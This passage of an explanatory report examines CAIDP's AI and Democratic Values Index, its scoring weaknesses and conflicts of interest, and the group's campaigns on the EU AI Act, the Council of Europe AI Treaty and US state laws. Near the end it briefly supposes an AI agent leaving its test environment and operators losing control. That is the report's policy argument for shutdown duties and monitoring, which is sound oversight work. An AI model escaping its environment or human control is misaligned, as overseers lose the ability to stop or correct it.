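Hickok and Rotenberg defended the method as non-partisan, pointing out that they had "reported favorably" on American leadership during Trump's first term. The 2020 edition praised his administration's executive orders and its support for the OECD AI Principles. But it also called American policymaking "opaque" and put the country in Tier III, the same tier as in 2026.

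### What countries earn by signing

A government earns points on metrics 1, 3, 10 and 12 by endorsing a document, and on metric 8 by naming the right goals in its own policy. It could earn these five of the 12 points without protecting anyone. China earned three of its five points in 2020 from two endorsements and its stated goals. All but one of the 30 countries received the full point for endorsing the Universal Declaration, so Germany and Kazakhstan scored the same on metric 3.

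The exception was Saudi Arabia, which got half a point. It still finished with 6 points, half a point above Taiwan and one tier higher. Saudi Arabia got a full point for endorsing the OECD AI Principles through the G20, the group of large economies, while Taiwan, which is shut out of many international bodies, got none. Without metrics 1 and 3, the two would have tied at 4.5 points.

CAIDP recognized part of this problem from the start. In the 2020 preface, Rotenberg wrote, "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." He said that scoring the two separately would draw attention to the gap between what countries say and what they do. That gap is visible in a country's individual answers but not in its total score, because a country can make up for weak implementation with endorsements.

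Rotenberg also says that CAIDP scores "objective, verifiable actions by national governments", using legal texts and official documents. This is a fair description of the endorsement metrics, since anyone can check whether a country signed. Implementation takes more judgement, and some of CAIDP's judgements are hard to defend. In 2020 it found no country had fully implemented the OECD AI Principles. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) gave top marks on that metric to Canada, France, Japan and South Korea because they had been central to developing and implementing the framework. But a country that helps to write international principles may still let its own police or welfare offices ignore them.

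CAIDP has made the human rights answers more consistent. In 2020 it gave Turkey half a point for implementing the Universal Declaration, although its chapter on Turkey noted that Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, considered the country "not free". Since the 2023 edition, CAIDP has based the answer on Freedom House's categories of free, partly free and not free. This leaves researchers less room to disagree, but a country's score on this metric depends on its general rights record and may have little to do with AI.

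The answers on public participation are the most puzzling. In 2020 Saudi Arabia got a "yes" and the United Kingdom a "no", even though the report's chapter on the UK described public parliamentary hearings on AI and a way to comment on the privacy regulator's guidance. CAIDP may have discounted these because the metric is about how a country makes its national AI policy.

According to Rotenberg's preface, members of the first team presented draft chapters at weekly meetings, discussed them in detail and then traded edits by email, and outside reviewers commented. This is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but it does not show whether two people working separately would give a country the same score. The Center could test that by having pairs of researchers score a sample of countries independently and publishing how often they agreed. Such a test matters more now that there are 1,483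 contributors instead of 23.

### Equal weights and Canada's place at the top

An independent body to oversee AI and a legal right to algorithmic transparency would most directly help the rejected job applicant with the gap in her record. The index covers these in metrics 7 and 9, which together are worth two points, the same as endorsing the Universal Declaration and the Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions.

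With equal weights, anyone can check the sum, and CAIDP cannot help a favoured country by adjusting the formula. But the choice of metrics is itself a kind of weighting, since the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration each count twice. Canada had the second-highest printed total in 2020, but on metrics 7 and 9 alone it would have come behind Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. That comparison slightly favours the European countries, because CAIDP gave a "yes" on metric 9 to every country under the EU's data protection law and left for a later review whether they had put the right into practice.

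Equal weights also make one of Rotenberg's claims doubtful. He says countries that exclude civil society "cannot achieve Tier I status". A country loses only one point for a "no" on public participation, so it could still score 11, more than Germany had when it was alone at the top in 2020. His claim is true only if Tier I now starts above 11 or CAIDP applies an extra rule.

Canada can lead the Index without a law written for AI because no metric requires one. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, Yoder and Randolph (2025) name Canada among the leaders but acknowledge that its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed to pass Parliament. Rotenberg lists the bill among Canada's strengths as "in progress" on one slide, but says on another that it failed and that Canada's rank reflects "existing strengths".

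The second explanation is more convincing. Canada has a general privacy law, a privacy commissioner who has investigated OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and rules for automated decisions by the federal government. Hickok has similarly argued that older laws in the United States already cover much of what AI does. But Canada's rules for federal decisions would not help someone rejected by a private employer's software. CAIDP recommends that Canada enact the failed bill, ensure independent oversight of AI and ratify the AI Treaty. A country in Tier I therefore does better than most on CAIDP's metrics, but CAIDP may still consider its protections incomplete.

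### CAIDP's interest in the results

In 2020 CAIDP gave countries credit for policies that resembled two texts with ties to CAIDP itself. Rotenberg had helped draft the Universal Guidelines, and the Social Contract for the Age of AI came from the Boston Global Forum. Michael Dukakis had founded both the forum and the institute that housed CAIDP. Governments had no formal way to endorse either text, so CAIDP gave no country a full point and gave half a point to those with similar policies.

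The UNESCO Recommendation and the AI Treaty are better choices, because governments adopted the Recommendation and can formally join the treaty. But CAIDP campaigned for the treaty and helped draft it. A government that takes CAIDP's advice to sign it can also expect a better score from CAIDP. It is reasonable for a rights group to value a treaty on rights, and the metric is public. It affects each country's score by at most one point, though that can be enough to change the country's tier.

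Several of the Index's admirers have ties to it or to CAIDP. Alain Berset, secretary general of the Council of Europe, which produced the treaty, has called the Index "a trusted global reference", and CAIDP gave him an award at the 2026 launch. CAIDP's website also carries endorsements from Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, who said her organisation was proud to partner with CAIDP, and from Wonki Min, who worked on the first edition and later sat on CAIDP's board. The World Privacy Forum disclosed in *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022) that its director had contributed to the Index.

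Puerta Pereira's review is more independent, but it describes how nine indexes work and does not test their results. Puerta Pereira considers the rights-based approach a strength of CAIDP's Index but warns that the Index may overlook technical or sectoral aspects of AI. None of its 12 metrics covers a particular sector, so someone who wanted to know how well a country regulates AI in hospitals, for example, would need to read that country's chapter.

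The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, has a more detailed design. Its researchers cover 138 countries and 19 subjects, including labour protection, children's rights and access to remedies. For each subject, they separately score government rules, government action, and the work of universities, companies and civil society. They then adjust the scores using outside data on how effective the rules, action and work are, and weight the three parts to produce a total, which is much harder to check by hand than CAIDP's. This method takes more account of what happens after a government announces a policy, although Puerta Pereira notes that it still measures commitments and policies rather than actual uses of AI.

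CAIDP may soon have better evidence for its metric on implementing the OECD AI Principles. In 2020 it complained that the OECD's tracking was "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive". The OECD has since built an index around the principles' five recommendations to policymakers (OECD's *AI Index*).

There is only limited evidence that the Index is used. The Utah legislature's website hosts the executive summary of the 2023 edition. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding an Exploration*, an essay on evaluating AI's effects on democracy country by country, cites the Index as an institution-backed example of related work. Rotenberg says the Index provides data "necessary to hold governments accountable", but he does not name a government that changed a law or policy because of its score.

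## Binding rules: the EU AI Act, the AI Treaty and US state laws

Alongside the Index, CAIDP has campaigned for binding rules since early 2021. On March 1, 2021, seven weeks before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, it told the European Parliament that democratic values needed "a global framework with legal force". It feared that mass surveillance and opaque systems would take hold before anyone could debate them. CAIDP's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* collects this and later statements, which are the organization's positions rather than Hickok's own.

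### How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that lawmakers modelled it on Europe's product safety rules. A toy maker must show that a toy is safe before selling it, and the Act makes similar demands of some AI developers, depending on what their systems are for:

- Banned uses include social scoring and seriously harmful manipulation.
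- High-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and border control, or in products such as medical devices. Their developers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

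General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because they have no single use. Their developers must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

Under the Act, the job applicant with the gap in her record would learn that the employer had used a high-risk system, and she could ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. But usually the developer itself would have certified that the software met the rules.

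### What CAIDP asked for and what the EU adopted

CAIDP responded to the Commission's proposal on July 28, 2021, and issued a longer list in early 2023, before the EU institutions negotiated the final text.

| CAIDP's request | Commission's 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric recognition for mass surveillance, including by gait or voice (2021) | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Similar ban, with exceptions and more conditions |
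| Ban emotion recognition (2021, 2023) | Mainly a duty to tell people about it | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban predictive policing (2021, 2023) | High-risk | Banned if based only on profiling or personality traits |
| Apply bans equally to public and private bodies (2021, 2023) | Social scoring banned for public authorities only | Social scoring banned for both |
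| Require impact assessments before use (2023) | No rights impact assessment | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Have independent third parties assess high-risk systems (2021, 2023) | Mostly self-assessment | Mostly self-assessment |
| Regulate general-purpose models (2023) | No specific duties | Separate set of duties |
| Remove the national security exclusion (2023) | Only military systems excluded | Military, defence and national security systems excluded |
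| Require termination of systems no longer under human control (2023) | People must be able to stop high-risk systems | Much the same |

The final law is closer than the proposal to CAIDP's requests on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, impact assessments and general-purpose models. But CAIDP was one of many groups asking for such changes. In November 2021, European Digital Rights and 119 other organisations jointly called for an Act built around fundamental rights. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) claims success in convincing the EU that rights impact assessments were needed. ChatGPT's popularity probably influenced the rules on general-purpose models more than any campaign did.

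At an earlier stage, CAIDP congratulated two parliamentary committees on amendments covering children's rights, group complaints and misinformation, which it said were three of its five initial recommendations on risks to society. This agreement does not necessarily show that CAIDP influenced the committees, because other groups may have asked for the same things.

The bans are narrower than CAIDP wanted. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, called the exceptions for live facial recognition "vast" and noted that police are exempt from the ban on using biometrics to infer traits such as race or sexuality. EPIC notes that the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, but in June 2023 the Parliament had voted to extend it to law enforcement and border management. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, Reclaim Your Face objects that states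 may still use emotion recognition for policing and border control.

National governments won much of this in the final talks. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the civic freedoms group ECNL, describes more than 36 hours of closed negotiations in which the Council presidency, representing the governments, pressed the Parliament to give way on national security and policing. ECNL warned that developers could exempt themselves from the whole Act by invoking national security.

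The impact assessments have weaknesses too. Organisations must list the risks to people, but Amnesty International found no explicit duty to prevent the harm. Most private employers do not have to carry out an assessment, so the applicant's employer could skip it.

Karine Caunes, director of CAIDP's new Brussels branch, still called the Act "a historic achievement", according to CAIDP's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act*. CAIDP then took part in drafting a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. In 2025, CAIDP complained that the third draft had made it "optional" to assess risks such as discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy. It wanted the phrase "signatories are encouraged" replaced with "signatories commit to".

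### The 2026 delay

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the changes to industry pressure and doubts that the EU could publish its guidance in time.

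The package also strengthened some protections. From December 2026, it bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It changed the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias (LexBlog, 2026). An auditor may need such data to check whether hiring software marks down people with disabilities.

The EU did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers, restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. The timetable fits Hickok's complaint that language models get too much attention. Regulators can already act against a chatbot's developer but must wait another year to enforce the main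 duties on hiring software.

In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), Amnesty and eight other groups urged lawmakers to reject the Omnibus for weakening protections. CAIDP was not among them, and neither it nor Hickok appears to have published a response.

### The AI Treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the AI Treaty on May 17, 2024. Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and set up independent oversight, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). They must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but they do not have to impose one, as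 Global Partners Digital (2024) points out.

These duties apply directly to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other private companies, each country can either apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other measures" consistent with its purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although those activities must respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

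By late October 2026, the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

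The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. Eight days before ratifying the treaty, it had agreed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, so it also postponed much of what it will do under the treaty.

In a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, CAIDP and other groups asked the treaty's negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. According to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Japan pushed to limit the treaty to public bodies. The EU proposed covering companies unless a country opted out, while the United States wanted to cover them only if a country opted in. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the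 US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* concludes that the American option won.

In April 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Caunes urged ministers to adopt the Assembly's amendments, but the treaty they approved in May still gave states a choice on private companies and kept the security exemption. CAIDP Europe had already said it was disappointed that the text "did not fully reach" private-sector systems, which it considered the most consequential.

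CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* says that the organisation had "worked closely" with the Council since work on the treaty began almost five years earlier. CAIDP commented on the drafts and attended as an observer, but in January 2023 it protested that the Council had excluded it and other civil society groups from the drafting group, so it had no direct part in negotiating the wording. The governments rejected its requests on private companies and national security. It did get the binding agreement it had pressed for, but the Parliamentary Assembly had called for action in 2020, warning that non-binding rules were not enough. Hoxtell (2025) argues in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy and that the exemptions will probably limit its effect.

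CAIDP now campaigns for the treaty's ratification anyway. On its petition page, *Endorse the AI Treaty!*, Stuart Russell describes the treaty as "a ground level of agreement" on managing AI.

### Using public contracts

Hickok has developed one proposal in a book of her own. *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices* (Hickok, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals and argues that public officials need to be able to check vendors' claims independently. "We still procure these systems like we do traditional software," she told Hindi (2024) in *UMSI lecturer Merve Hickok publishes new book on dangers of AI*.

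Ordinary purchasing rules suit products that work the same way wherever they are installed, but an AI system may work well on the vendor's test data and badly on a city's own records. Its accuracy may also fall as the population or the software changes. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* quotes a health official in Catalonia who wanted contracts to require testing on Catalan data before deployment and continuous monitoring for bias and safety.

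Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Its contract could require the vendor to:

- test the software on the city's past claims before launch and report how often it wrongly flags different groups, such as disabled claimants;
- let an independent auditor examine the software and repeat the test every six months;
- record the reasons for each flag, so that a claimant can challenge it;
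- suspend the software without charge if wrongful flags exceed an agreed rate.

The city can impose these terms without waiting for a legislature, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If it leaves them out, the vendor benefits. *The contractual vacuum* warns that suppliers exploit loose wording to reuse public data for training, keep it longer, and leave the government with the cost of mistakes.

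But a claimant whose benefits stop is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. The city might also prefer not to publicise errors in a system it chose. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* argues that the task should not be left to procurement, and notes that no British regulator is directly responsible for monitoring AI across the public sector. Hickok's proposal works better as an addition to law than as a replacement for it, and she has asked for laws as well.

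### State laws and the duty to shut down

In the United States, CAIDP has defended states' power to make their own AI rules. On May 13, 2025, it urged the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose federal preemption, which would let Congress override state AI laws. A provision then before Congress would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing", according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Given that margin, CAIDP's letter is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

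The Trump administration has continued to seek preemption of state laws. The dispute matters partly because these laws may have a greater effect together than they seem to separately. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that laws in three states together come close to a system comparable to the EU AI Act.

On July 21, 2026, CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of AI experts filed a court brief supporting California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. In its 2023 complaint, CAIDP had accused OpenAI of secrecy about training data, and Hickok made a similar point in *AI governance is a function of trust*: "Right now, we don't know what's in most models".

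A public summary would help researchers look for likely sources of bias and help artists or publishers find out whether a developer may have used their work. A rejected job applicant could not learn from it why software had ranked her low, because that also depends on how the employer set up the software and used the score.

CAIDP also supports red lines, meaning limits that no safeguard or benefit would justify crossing. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and another concerns loss of control. The Universal Guidelines for AI require an institution to shut down a system if humans can no longer control it. In early 2023, CAIDP asked the EU to adopt this duty. It also lists an October 2025 event on AI red lines at the University of California, Berkeley, among its activities.

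The duty differs from the pause CAIDP sought in its FTC complaint, which would have stopped new releases whether or not anyone had lost control. It is also stricter than the EU's requirement that people be able to stop a high-risk system, because the operator would have to use that power.

To be useful, a termination duty would need triggers that come before a complete loss of control, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and continuous monitoring to detect them. An operator that has completely lost control may be unable to shut the system down, and one that has not noticed will not try. California alleges that OpenAI did not notice during the Hugging Face attack.

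### The cost to innovation

At the 2023 hearing, Eric Schmidt said that Europe would lead in regulation and nothing else. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the argument more weight in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. White & Case (2026) recall that he criticized "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" for holding back innovation. Companies have since asked for further cuts to the rules. In its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), Meta complained that the Commission's plans were too limited given the size of Europe's "growing competitiveness gap".

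Private investment in AI was about five times as high in the United States as in Europe in 2024, at $109 billion against €19 billion, according to BISI's *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*. But the AI Act entered into force only in August of that year, and none of its duties applied until 2025, so the figures are poor evidence against it. Companies may still have held back in anticipation, and older European rules may have discouraged some investment. Csernatoni (2025) argues that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure, and that deregulation would weaken democratic oversight.

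Hickok replied at the hearing, and has argued since, that trust leads to adoption and investment. CAIDP likewise told EU lawmakers that it "fundamentally" disagreed that rules for trustworthy AI were at odds with innovation. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) describes the EU's similar, decade-long belief that comprehensive, stable rules would encourage growth. The EU's recent change of course is therefore awkward for Hickok.

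Some evidence supports her. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* reports that state AI laws do not hinder the adoption of generative AI and may help it. However, the group campaigns for AI safeguards, and states that regulate AI may have high adoption for other reasons, such as a large technology industry.

Hickok also cites Japan and Vietnam as countries that use regulation to encourage responsible adoption, and says that AI investment in the United Kingdom is stalling partly because the rules are unclear. She gives no figures for either claim. She praises the two Asian countries for "offering guidance, not just penalties". Japan's AI law relies on cooperation rather than fines, so it is weak evidence that a law as demanding as the EU's would also encourage responsible adoption.

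Her argument is strongest on adoption. A hospital may be more willing to buy diagnostic software that has been independently tested, and a small firm may invest once it knows the rules. Schmidt was more concerned with who builds the most advanced systems. Both could be partly right, since Europe could become good at using AI safely and still buy most of it from American companies.

The Omnibus partly supports Hickok's point about clarity. White & Case warned that changing the rules so close to the August 2026 deadline could create problems and uncertainty for businesses. Firms that had prepared early had spent money on duties that their competitors could now put off for more than a year. But the EU had set deadlines before its guidance was ready, so some of the uncertainty came from the original law.
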